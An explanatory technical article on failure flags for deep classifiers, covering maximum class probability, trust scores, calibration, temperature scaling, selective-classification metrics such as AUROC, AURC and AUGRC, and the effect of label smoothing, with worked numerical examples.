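# Trust scores and maximum class probability as failure flags for deep classifiers: what they detect and why they do not repair predictions

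## What is a failure flag, and how is its quality measured?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as a photograph to an animal species or a tissue scan to "tumour" or "healthy". A deep classifier does this with a neural network of many layers, trained on examples that people have labelled. The network returns a label for every input, even when the label is wrong or the input belongs to none of its classes. A failure flag marks the labels that are probably wrong. It consists of a score for each label and a threshold, and it marks a label when the score falls below the threshold.

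Two simple scores can serve as failure flags. The maximum class probability (MCP), which many papers call maximum softmax probability, is the largest probability in the network's output. The trust score compares the input's distance to labelled training examples of the predicted class with its distance to examples of other classes. Both work on a trained network without retraining it, and a low value of either signals doubt. How to handle a flagged prediction is a separate decision. A hospital might pass a flagged scan to a doctor, for example. The option of withholding an answer predates deep learning. C.-K. Chow analysed it for character recognition in 1957.

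### From an input to a label

The network first turns the input into features, a list of numbers that summarises what its layers have extracted. ViT-B/16, a common image model, has 768 of them. A final linear layer then turns the features into one number per class, the logit. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, write this step as z = Wφ(x) + b, where φ(x) stands for the features of input x, W for a table of learned weights and b for one learned offset per class. Logits can be negative and have no natural scale, so a last function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities:

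p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))]

K is the number of classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one.

Suppose a network classifies photographs as cat, fox or dog, and produces the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for one of them. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to about 11.21. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the probabilities 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Cat has the largest probability, so the network predicts "cat" with a maximum class probability (MCP) of 0.66.

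That 0.66 has the form of a probability, but two thirds of such photographs may not really show cats. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a network as calibrated if, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, we can expect 80 to be right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, we sort the predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

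A score's ranking is the order in which it places predictions, from most to least trustworthy, and it determines how well a threshold can separate right labels from wrong ones. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, stress that ranking and calibration can each exist without the other. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and gives every prediction a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not rank the predictions at all. Halving all the scores of a well-ranked classifier preserves the ranking but ruins the calibration. A flag needs only the ranking, because its user can choose the threshold on a separate set of labelled examples, whatever the scale of the score.

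Better calibration therefore does little to improve a flag. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one constant. With a constant of 2, the cat photograph's probabilities become 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. The confidence drops, but cat is still the top class, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) adds that if the user fixes the share of predictions to accept, any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores also leaves the flag's choices unchanged. Temperature scaling can change how a few predictions rank, since the softmax is not linear, but the gain is small.

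### Three situations that call for a flag

A misclassification is a wrong label for an input that belongs to one of the known classes. For example, a network whose classes include both fox and cat might label an image of an ordinary fox "cat".

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data, and its correct label may or may not be one of the classifier's classes. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary classifier that tells apes from bears. An ape of a breed missing from the training data is out of distribution, but "ape" is still the right label, and the network may well predict it. A meerkat or a house number belongs to neither class, so any label the network predicts is an error.

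An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to cause an error, often by a change too slight for a person to notice. An altered picture of a fox still shows a fox, so the error looks like an ordinary misclassification. But an attacker who knows which score the system uses to flag failures can search for a change that causes the error and also keeps that score high.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated detecting misclassifications and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as two related tasks, and dealt with adversarial inputs in separate work. The distinction matters in practice because a change that improves performance on one task can worsen it on the other. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-100, a collection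 of small photographs in 100 classes, with and without CutMix, a technique that alters the training images. CutMix made it easier to detect out-of-distribution images of handwritten digits but harder to detect misclassified photographs. Li and colleagues therefore give each prediction two scores with separate thresholds, one for whether the input belongs to the training distribution and one for whether the label is trustworthy. They count it as a failure when their system accepts an out-of-distribution input.

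Jaeger and colleagues object to a related practice. Many papers claim to detect a classifier's errors but test only whether a score identifies inputs unlike the training data. Such a test penalises a high confidence score on a correctly labelled image of an unfamiliar ape, and rewards one on a mislabelled image of a familiar ape.

### Two classifiers for comparison

Some classification errors are unavoidable because identical-looking inputs can belong to different classes. Suppose that 70% of all photographs with exactly the same blurred shape show cats and 30% show foxes. The best rule is to answer "cat" every time, which is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes-optimal classifier applies this rule to every input by picking the class with the highest true probability given that input. No classifier working from the same inputs has a lower error rate, but the rate is above zero wherever classes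 overlap. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so nobody can build the Bayes-optimal classifier for them, but it serves as a theoretical limit to compare real classifiers against.

The nearest-neighbour classifier, by contrast, is easy to build. It stores the training examples, measures the distance from a new input to each of them, and returns the label of the closest one or the majority label among the closest few. It can measure distance using raw pixels or a network's features, and the results depend heavily on that choice. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) describes the trust score as a measure of agreement between the network and a modified nearest-neighbour classifier.

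### Measuring a flag on ten predictions

Suppose a classifier has labelled ten inputs, and a person has checked the labels and found seven right and three wrong. The table lists these invented predictions from highest score to lowest. Its last two columns show what happens if the user accepts every prediction down to that row.

| Rank | Score | Label | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
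| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.91 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.88 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.72 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.61 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.55 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.41 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

A threshold of 0.75 flags the last four predictions. These include two of the three wrong predictions, for a true alarm rate of 67%, and two of the seven correct ones, for a false alarm rate of 29%. The flag's precision, the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, is two in four, or 50%.

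At the same threshold, coverage, the share of predictions that the user accepts, is 60%. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, is one in six, or 17%, compared with 30% without a flag. The wrong label at rank 3 is still accepted. Only a threshold above 0.95 would reject it, and that would mean rejecting eight out of ten predictions.

All these figures change with the threshold. To judge the score itself, researchers use measures that cover every threshold. The most common is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots true alarms against false alarms. It equals the probability that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random wrong one, with a tie counted as half. The table has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a correct and a wrong prediction. The correct one scores higher in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 15/21, or 71%. Random ranking would give 50%, and perfect ranking would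 give 100%.

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. For the ten predictions, the risk is zero up to 20% coverage, jumps to 33% when the confident error is included, falls to 14% at 70% coverage and ends at 30%, the classifier's error rate on all ten. The curve is much smoother on a large test set. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plotted it for a CIFAR-100 network with MCP as the score and 10,000 test images. The risk was about 29% at full coverage and about 6% for the half of the predictions with the highest MCP.

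### What the summary measures hide

AUROC does not measure how often the classifier errs. A network with 60% accuracy and one with 99% accuracy can both have an AUROC of 90%, but the first will leave far more errors unflagged. AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would choose.

AUPR-Error is the area under the curve that plots the flag's precision against the share of errors it catches. It concentrates on the errors, which are usually the rare class. For the ten predictions it comes to about 68%. AUPR-Error can mislead because it depends on how common errors are: a random flag's precision equals the error rate. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, the AUROC of MCP fell from 93% on CIFAR-10, an easier collection with ten classes, to 87% on CIFAR-100, while AUPR-Error rose from 43% to 62%. The flag was worse at separating right from wrong predictions on CIFAR-100, but AUPR-Error rose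 because the share of errors grew from 5% to 21%.

The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate treats correct predictions as the positives. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) explains it as the probability that an error passes when the threshold is set so that 95% of correct predictions pass. In the table, all seven correct predictions must pass to reach 95%, so the threshold has to accept everything down to rank 9. That includes two of the three errors, which gives a false positive rate of 67%. The measure describes the flag's performance only at that threshold.

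AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve, in practice the average of the last column of the table. For the ten predictions it is 0.187, and lower is better. The curve must end at the classifier's error rate, so AURC depends on both how often the classifier is right and how well the score ranks its predictions. As a result, a random score on an accurate classifier can have a lower AURC than a perfect score on a less accurate one. Geifman and colleagues show that a perfect score on a classifier with error rate r has an AURC of about r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), which is 0.050 for an error rate of 30%. A random score leaves the selective risk at r whatever the coverage, so its AURC is r, or 0.04 for a classifier with 96% accuracy.

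Excess AURC (e-AURC) is meant to remove the effect of the classifier's accuracy. It subtracts the AURC that a perfect ordering of the same predictions would have. For the ten predictions, a perfect ordering has an AURC of 0.065, which leaves an excess of 0.122. The correction is incomplete, as *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) demonstrates with two hypothetical models of 20% and 80% accuracy. By the formulas above, random scores have an e-AURC of 0.18 on the model with 80% accuracy and 0.32 on the model with 20%, although they are equally useless as flags on both.

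An e-AURC of zero is also unattainable in practice. It requires ranking every correct prediction above every incorrect one, but where classes overlap, no score computed from the input can determine which predictions are correct. If every input were a blurred shape with a 70% chance of being a cat, no flag could beat chance, even for the Bayes-optimal classifier. Rabanser and Papernot list this irreducible noise among the reasons real scores fall short of the ideal curve, along with weak classifiers, poor ranking, small test sets and shifts in the data.

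Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that AURC can also get worse when both accuracy and AUROC improve. An error at the top of the confidence ranking raises the selective risk at every coverage, and most of all at low coverage, where few accepted predictions dilute it. Among ten predictions, an error at rank 1 adds 29 times as much to AURC as an error at rank 10. On CIFAR-10, AURC was better for a system with lower accuracy and poorer ranking because its rival had made a few very confident errors. Many of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled in the test set, so AURC partly reflected bad data.

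Their replacement is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. It divides the accepted errors by all predictions instead of by the accepted ones, and averages the result over all coverages. An error at rank 1 then weighs ten times as much as one at rank 10. The measure follows directly from accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

For the ten predictions this gives 0.060 + 0.045 = 0.105. The first term comes from imperfect ranking, and no flag can remove the second. AUGRC still mixes accuracy with the quality of the flag, but in known proportions, and it improves whenever either of them does. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

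*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) still uses e-AURC as its main measure because of the weight it puts on confident errors, which never trigger a referral. It reports that the two measures rank its systems similarly (a rank correlation of 0.91). Shin and Kim report both measures, which seems sensible because a security team and a designer of general methods have different reasons to worry about confident errors.

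It can be reasonable to include accuracy in the measure because some scoring methods change the network during training. If such a method makes the classifier less accurate, the added errors may be easy to detect, and AUROC then rises even though the system is worse. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC for this reason, and *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) argues that AUROC comparisons are fair only between scores on the same classifier. The problem may be less serious in practice, since *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) found a rank correlation of only 0.03 between AUROC and accuracy across 523 ImageNet models. It hardly arises for MCP and the trust score, because both can be computed for the same network without changing its predicted labels. Accuracy is then fixed, so AUROC and AUGRC must rank the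 two scores in the same order, and AUROC is a fair basis for comparing them.

Networks often give many predictions the same score, especially near 1, and the measured quality of a flag should not depend on the order in which tied predictions are stored. *ShiftGuard* (2026) handles this by averaging over random orders within each tied group, and reports calibration separately from ranking. Every measure so far also weighs all errors equally, so calling a malignant mole benign counts as much as the reverse. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and hence the same AURC and e-AURC, even though one system's errors have worse consequences.

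### Flagging and repairing

All of these measures take the predicted labels as fixed. Corbière and colleagues state that they aim to recognise when a prediction may be wrong, without changing the network's accuracy. Even a perfect flag only shows whether a label is wrong. Repairing predictions means replacing flagged labels so that overall accuracy rises, which requires some way to determine the right label.

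The ten predictions show the difference between flagging errors and correcting them. At a threshold of 0.75, the flag marks four labels, two of which are right. Replacing all four would make those two wrong, so accuracy would stay at 70% even if both wrong labels were corrected. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 leaves one flagged label, which is wrong, so replacing it cannot lower accuracy. But with three classes, two candidates remain, and the score of 0.41 does not identify the right one. Knowing that a label is wrong is enough to determine the right label only when there are two classes.

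## Why does the maximum class probability reveal errors at all?

The maximum class probability (MCP) is the network's estimate of the chance that its label is right. If that estimate were exact, no other score could flag errors better. Real networks only approximate it, but flagging errors only requires ranking predictions by how likely they are to be correct, and training usually gets that ranking roughly right.

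### The ideal case

If the softmax output equals the true class probabilities for every input, a network that predicts the most probable class is right with probability MCP and wrong with probability 1 − MCP.

C.-K. Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the best rule for rejecting, or withholding, a label. Let a wrong label cost 1 and a rejection cost c. Accepting a label costs 1 − MCP on average, so rejection is cheaper whenever 1 − MCP exceeds c:

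reject if MCP < 1 − c

Suppose a wrong label on a scan costs a hospital €500 and a doctor's review costs €100. Then c is 100/500 = 0.2, and the threshold is 0.8. Accepting a label with an MCP of 0.66 would cost 0.34 × €500 = €170 on average, so the hospital should pay for the review. Accepting a label with an MCP of 0.95 would cost €25 on average, so the hospital should accept it. If reviews cost €200, the threshold would drop to 0.6, and the hospital should accept both labels. This assumes the doctor is always right. If not, the expected cost of the doctor's mistakes should be added to the review cost when calculating c.

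*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) limits the rejection cost c to values below 0.5, so rejection is always the better choice when a label is less than 50% likely to be right. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost that can vary by input. For example, if a review cost more at night, the threshold would be lower then.

Many users cannot assign a loss to a rejection, but have a limit on the error rate among accepted labels or a fixed number of cases that their experts can review. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the same kind of strategy is optimal in all three situations. It predicts with the Bayes-optimal classifier and accepts the labels whose expected loss is below a threshold. (It may need to choose randomly whether to accept labels exactly at the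 threshold to meet the target.) When the number of reviews is fixed, this is optimal because swapping an accepted label with an MCP of 0.7 for a rejected one with an MCP of 0.9 lowers the expected number of errors by 0.2.

The argument holds only if all errors are equally serious. Suppose calling a malignant mole benign has a loss of 50, and the reverse has a loss of 1. A "benign" label with an MCP of 0.95 then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, while a "malignant" label with an MCP of 0.60 has an expected loss of 0.4. MCP ranks the first label as safer, although it is the one a doctor should check. The optimal score in the theorem by Franc and colleagues is the expected loss of the label, which equals 1 − MCP only when every error has a loss of 1.

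True probabilities would also let a user calculate the expected error rate without checking any labels. If 600 of 1,000 inputs have an MCP of 0.99, 300 have 0.80 and 100 have 0.50, the expected number of errors is 6 + 60 + 50 = 116. Rejecting the 100 inputs at 0.50 would discard an expected 50 correct labels and leave 66 expected errors among the other 900, so the selective risk would fall from 11.6% to 7.3%.

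### What training provides instead

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −ln p(y) over the training examples, where p(y) is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. This loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true class probabilities. If a training set contained many copies of one blurred shape, 70% labelled "cat" and the rest "fox", an output of 0.7 for "cat" would give an average loss of 0.61. An output of 0.5 would give 0.69, and an output of 0.99 would give 1.39. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) write out the general result in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. Averaged over the true distribution of the data, cross-entropy equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities and the network's output, which measures how far apart the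 two distributions are and is zero only when they coincide.

Real training sets are finite, however, and a photograph usually appears in them once, with one label. The loss on that photograph is lowest when the network gives its label a probability of 1. Once the network predicts the label correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its logits, which doesn't change the prediction. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, recount this argument and add that developers often tune modern classifiers for accuracy rather than for the quality of their probabilities. A network may also fit some kinds of input much better than others.

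*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the single threshold in Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are only estimates, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose a network overstates its probabilities for "fox" by 0.1 but is accurate for "cat". A shared threshold of 0.8 then accepts fox labels that have only a 70% chance of being right.

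Errors in the maximum class probability harm the flag when they vary between predictions so that some wrong labels get higher probabilities than correct ones. If the order of the predictions stays the same, the flag works just as well.

### The original experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel established maximum class probability (MCP) as the baseline for detecting errors in deep classifiers. They trained ordinary networks on several tasks, recorded the MCP of each test prediction, and measured how well it separated right predictions from wrong ones. They used a three-layer network with 256 neurons per layer for the handwritten digits of MNIST, and wide residual networks, which are deep image classifiers, for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The text models ranged from a linear classifier for film reviews to a recurrent network that tagged words in the *Wall Street Journal* with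 their parts of speech.

| Task | Test error | AUROC of MCP | Mean MCP on wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 1.7% | 97% | 86% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 5.0% | 93% | 80% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 82% | 74% |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 topics | 7.3% | 89% | 53% |
| Reuters news, 6 topics | 2.5% | 89% | 77% |
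| Reuters news, 40 topics | 7.6% | 91% | 62% |
| Parts of speech, newspaper | 3.7% | 96% | 71% |
| Parts of speech, tweets | 12.6% | 89% | 69% |

AUROC is well above the chance level of 50% on every task, even though the networks gave their wrong labels high probabilities. On MNIST, wrong labels had an average MCP of 86%, but the flag still works because most correct labels had an even higher MCP. Flagging only predictions with an MCP below 50% would miss many of the errors.

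Hendrycks and Gimpel conclude that MCP is misleading as a direct measure of confidence. The last column is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A perfectly calibrated classifier that gave every prediction an MCP of 98% would be wrong 2% of the time, and those errors would also have a mean MCP of 98%. Their test with Gaussian noise is more convincing, because the digit network gave the noise images a mean MCP of 91% even though they contain no digit. MCP still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%.

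Results on other out-of-distribution inputs varied. MCP separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. With the newspaper tagger, it separated newspaper text from weblogs with an AUROC of only 61%, and the mean MCP on the weblogs was 93%. For tweets, which resemble newspaper prose less than weblogs do, the AUROC was 80%.

One of Hendrycks and Gimpel's speech experiments suggests that MCP reflects how hard an input is to classify, and so carries little information about changes that leave the input almost as easy to classify as before. They added background noise, such as street or restaurant sounds, to recordings, and the error rate of a network that recognised speech sounds was 30.4%, against 29.7% on the original test set. MCP detected the altered recordings (and some in Chinese) with an average AUROC of 80%. An extra component, trained to recognise distorted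 inputs with the help of a reconstruction of the input, reached 97%.

### Why temperature can change the ranking

Many papers conclude that temperature scaling leaves MCP's ranking untouched. That is true for two classes but not in general. Let T be the temperature, the constant that divides the logits, and let d(j) be the gap between the top logit and the logit of another class j. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the largest exponential gives

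MCP = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(−d(j)/T)]

where the sum runs over all classes except the predicted one. With two classes, the sum has a single term. A larger gap then means a higher MCP at every temperature, so the order of predictions cannot change. With more classes, MCP depends on several gaps, and temperature changes their relative weight.

Consider two inputs to a classifier with ten classes. For input A, the second-highest logit is 1 below the highest, and the other eight are so low that they contribute almost nothing to the softmax sum. For input B, the other nine logits are each 3.5 below the highest.

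| Temperature | MCP of input A | MCP of input B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 | B |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.79 | B |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.26 | A |

At a temperature of 1, each of B's rivals contributes exp(−3.5) = 0.03 to the sum, or 0.27 together, while A's rival contributes 0.37. At a temperature of 3, each of B's rivals contributes 0.31, or 2.80 together, while A's contributes 0.72. The order flips at about 1.14. At very low temperatures, only the nearest rival matters, so MCP ranks predictions by the gap between the top two logits. At very high temperatures, all classes count, so it ranks them by the gap between the top logit and the average logit.

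A numerical example by Rabanser and Papernot shows that such a reversal can occur with only three classes. In a four-class example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), three images rank A, B, C at a temperature of 1, but B, A, C at 0.3 and A, C, B at 3. Because temperature can change the ranking, *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports risk-coverage results with and without temperature scaling.

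How much this matters in practice depends on the network. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* found that temperature scaling improved AUROC for most of the 523 ImageNet models it covered, although Rabanser and Papernot expect little effect. (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.) In Cattelan and Silva's experiments, a well-chosen temperature raised one network's AUROC from 77% to 86% and had no effect on another's.

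### Other scores from the same logits

MCP uses only the largest probability. Several other scores combine the same logits differently, with almost no extra computation. In the table, p₁ and p₂ are the two largest probabilities, z₁ and z₂ are the two largest logits, and the sums run over all classes. The last column gives each score for a photograph with the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, fox and dog. Higher values mean more confidence.

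| Score | Formula | Cat photograph |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | p₁ | 0.66 |
| Softmax margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0.42 |
| Logit margin | z₁ − z₂ | 1.0 |
| Negative entropy | Σ p(k) ln p(k) | −0.85 |
| Negative Gini index | Σ p(k)² − 1 | −0.50 |
| Maximum logit | z₁ | 2.0 |
| Energy score | T ln Σ exp(z(k)/T) | 2.42 (T = 1) |

With two classes, both margins, the entropy and the Gini index all rank predictions exactly as MCP does. With three, they can disagree. For example, MCP is 0.50 for both (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). The margin ranks the second output as more confident because its nearest rival is weaker, while entropy and the Gini index rank the first as more confident because it leaves only two real candidates. If the probabilities were true, both predictions would have a 50% chance of being wrong, so neither ranking would help. These scores can beat MCP only when the probabilities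 are inaccurate in a way that the other classes' probabilities reveal.

Granese and colleagues proposed DOCTOR in 2021 to detect misclassifications. It has two versions, which estimate the chance of error as 1 − Σ p(k)² and 1 − p₁ respectively, and each rejects a label when the odds of error exceed a limit γ. Cattelan and Silva show that, when DOCTOR has no access to the network's internals, the first version is the Gini index and the second is MCP with a threshold of 1/(1 + γ). The original results for the second version differ slightly from those for MCP, and Cattelan and Silva suspect the difference is a numerical effect of testing too few thresholds.

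The maximum logit and the energy score reflect the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Adding 5 to all three logits of the cat photograph leaves every probability unchanged but raises the maximum logit to 7.0 and the energy score to 7.42. At a temperature of 1, ln MCP equals the maximum logit minus the energy score, so MCP measures only how far the top logit is above the others.

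The energy score came from work on out-of-distribution inputs. In *IGEOOD*, Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) list it alongside ODIN, another detector of such inputs, whose simplest form is the softmax with a temperature. Their method compares the whole probability vector with a typical output for each class. Xia and colleagues found that out-of-distribution scores perform poorly at rejecting misclassifications on familiar inputs.

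### Normalising the logits

MCP ranks predictions badly for some accurate networks. EfficientNet-V2-XL, an ImageNet classifier, is an extreme case. Its selective risk never falls below 5%, however few predictions the user accepts, and rises again at low coverage. To find out whether a different score computed from the same logits could solve the problem, Cattelan and Silva tested more than 20 methods on 84 trained ImageNet classifiers. They tuned any adjustable settings on 5,000 labelled images and measured the results on the other 45,000.

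Their best method subtracts the average logit m from every logit, divides by the overall size of the result, and takes the maximum:

score = (z₁ − m) / (Σ |z(k) − m|^p)^(1/p)

The exponent p determines how strongly the largest logits dominate the denominator. Trying whole numbers up to 10 is enough, and fewer than 500 labelled images, or one for every two classes, were enough to choose p. Dividing all logits by a constant leaves this score unchanged, so it needs no temperature.

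The table gives the AUROC of each score on EfficientNet-V2-XL and on VGG16, an older and less accurate network.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | 77.3% | 86.6% |
| MCP, temperature chosen for calibration | 81.1% | 86.5% |
| MCP, temperature chosen for ranking | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| Softmax margin | 79.9% | 86.0% |
| Logit margin | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| Negative entropy | 68.9% | 85.6% |
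| Negative Gini index | 76.7% | 86.5% |
| Maximum logit | 63.5% | 78.8% |
| Normalised maximum logit | 87.4% | 85.5% |

With the normalised score, EfficientNet-V2-XL reaches a 2% error rate at 55% coverage, while with MCP it could not reach that error rate at any coverage. On VGG16, no score meaningfully beats MCP. The new scores gave considerable gains on 58 of the 84 networks, but not on the other 26. Cattelan and Silva therefore recommend returning to MCP whenever the alternative brings no gain on the labelled images.

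Networks with very high MCPs tended to rank their predictions well, and the networks that gained most were underconfident. The researchers had expected the badly ranked networks to be overconfident. With 1,000 classes, a network can spread a lot of probability over unlikely classes. In EfficientNet-B3, a smaller relative of EfficientNet-V2-XL, the classes ranked 100th and lower together contributed twice as much to the softmax sum as the second-ranked class. This resembles input B in the temperature example, where many weak competing classes outweighed one strong one. A low temperature, the logit margin and the normalised score all reduce the influence of these unlikely classes, which is why they help the same networks. The temperatures that gave the best ranking were generally below 1, whereas an overconfident network needs a temperature above 1 for calibration.

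The gains persisted when Cattelan and Silva tuned the score on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied it to corrupted ones. At the second of five corruption levels, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 81% to 59%. To restore 81% accuracy among accepted labels, a user could accept 52% of the network's labels with MCP and 59% with the normalised score.

### How label smoothing damages the ranking

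Cattelan and Silva suspected that training methods with softened labels, most commonly label smoothing, cause the underconfidence. Label smoothing takes a share α of the labelled class's target probability of 1 and spreads it evenly over all K classes, including the labelled one. With three classes and α = 0.1, the target for a cat photograph becomes 0.93 for "cat" and 0.03 each for "fox" and "dog". The method often improves accuracy, and many recipes for training ImageNet models include it by default, sometimes without mentioning it.

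Label smoothing can make MCP a worse failure flag, although in theory it should have no effect. A network that learned the smoothed targets perfectly would output (1 − α) times the true probability plus α/K, which lowers every MCP but keeps the order. Xia and colleagues trained image classifiers on ImageNet, and networks that label each pixel of a street scene, with different values of α and everything else unchanged. Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate at high coverage but raised it at low coverage, and more smoothing did more harm. At a target error rate of 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed model had close to zero coverage. In one street scene, both a smoothed and an ordinary network mistook part of the pavement for road, but only the smoothed one did so with high confidence.

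The explanation lies in how smoothing changes the training updates. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, it adds a downward push on the top logit of

α (1 − P(error) − 1/K)

where P(error) is the true chance that the predicted label is wrong. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the push is 0.095 for a prediction with a 5% chance of error and 0.040 for one with a 60% chance. If a network fits some inputs poorly, two predictions can start with the same MCP but different chances of error. Smoothing then lowers the confidence of the sound prediction more than that of the doubtful one.

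Xia and colleagues checked the explanation on test images. Among predictions with equal MCP, the smoothed network's errors had higher top logits than its correct predictions, while the ordinary network showed almost no difference. They also tested the networks on a mix of ImageNet photographs and sketches of the same classes. The networks had not trained on the sketches and fitted them less well. Xia and colleagues then accepted each network's 9,088 predictions with the highest MCP, a tenth of the total. The ordinary network made 168 errors among these, and the networks smoothed with α at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 made 470, 774 and 905. Most of the additional errors were on sketches.

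Logit normalisation works on smoothed networks because it uses differences between predictions' top logits that the softmax discards. Suppose a prediction over 1,000 classes has leading logits of 20 and 19, another has 12 and 11, and all other logits are zero. MCP is 0.73 for both. With p = 4, the normalised score is 0.862 for the first and 0.875 for the second, so the first ranks lower. In a smoothed network, the first is also more likely to be wrong. Ranking by the raw maximum logit would reverse this order and make error detection worse. On networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, Xia and colleagues found that normalisation made little difference, since the top logit adds almost no information beyond MCP.

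## How does the trust score work, and what does it guarantee?

MCP and the other logit scores come from the output of the network whose labels are in doubt. The trust score adds evidence from the training data by measuring how close the input lies to the labelled examples of each class. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* because a classifier's confidence can rank its predictions badly, even after calibration. The calculation needs only the predicted label and a way to measure distance, so it works for any classifier.

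### Filtering each class

A single odd training example, such as a fox labelled "cat", can make a class seem close to inputs that do not belong to it. Algorithm 1 of Jiang and colleagues removes such examples before scoring. For each example in a class, it finds the radius of the smallest ball centred on that example that contains k examples of the class, counting the example itself. A large radius means the example lies in a sparse region. The algorithm discards the fraction α of the class with the largest radii.

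Suppose two numbers describe each photograph, so that every photograph is a point on a plane. The training set has five cats, four foxes and four dogs:

- cats at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (4, 4)
- foxes at (6, 5), (7, 5), (6, 6) and (7, 6)
- dogs at (4, 9), (5, 9), (4, 10) and (5, 10)

Let k be 2 and α be 0.2. The radius is then the distance to the nearest other example of the class. The first four cats each have a radius of 1. The cat at (4, 4) has a radius of 4.24, its distance to the cat at (1, 1). A fifth of five is one, so the algorithm discards the cat at (4, 4). A fifth of four is less than one, so all the foxes and dogs remain.

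### Comparing two distances

Algorithm 2 computes the score of a prediction. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest remaining example of every class. The rival class is the nearest class other than the predicted one, and the score is a ratio:

trust score = distance to the rival class / distance to the predicted class

A new photograph lies at (4, 5). The table shows its distance to each class and the trust score it would get if the network labelled it "cat" or "fox".

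| Examples used | Cats | Foxes | Dogs | Score of "cat" | Score of "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest, no filter | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2/1 = 2.0 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Nearest, after the filter | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 4/2 = 2.0 |
| Second nearest, no filter | 5 | 2.24 | 4.12 | 2.24/5 = 0.45 | 4.12/2.24 = 1.84 |

Without the filter, the outlying cat makes "cat" look trustworthy and "fox" look doubtful. Removing it reverses both verdicts.

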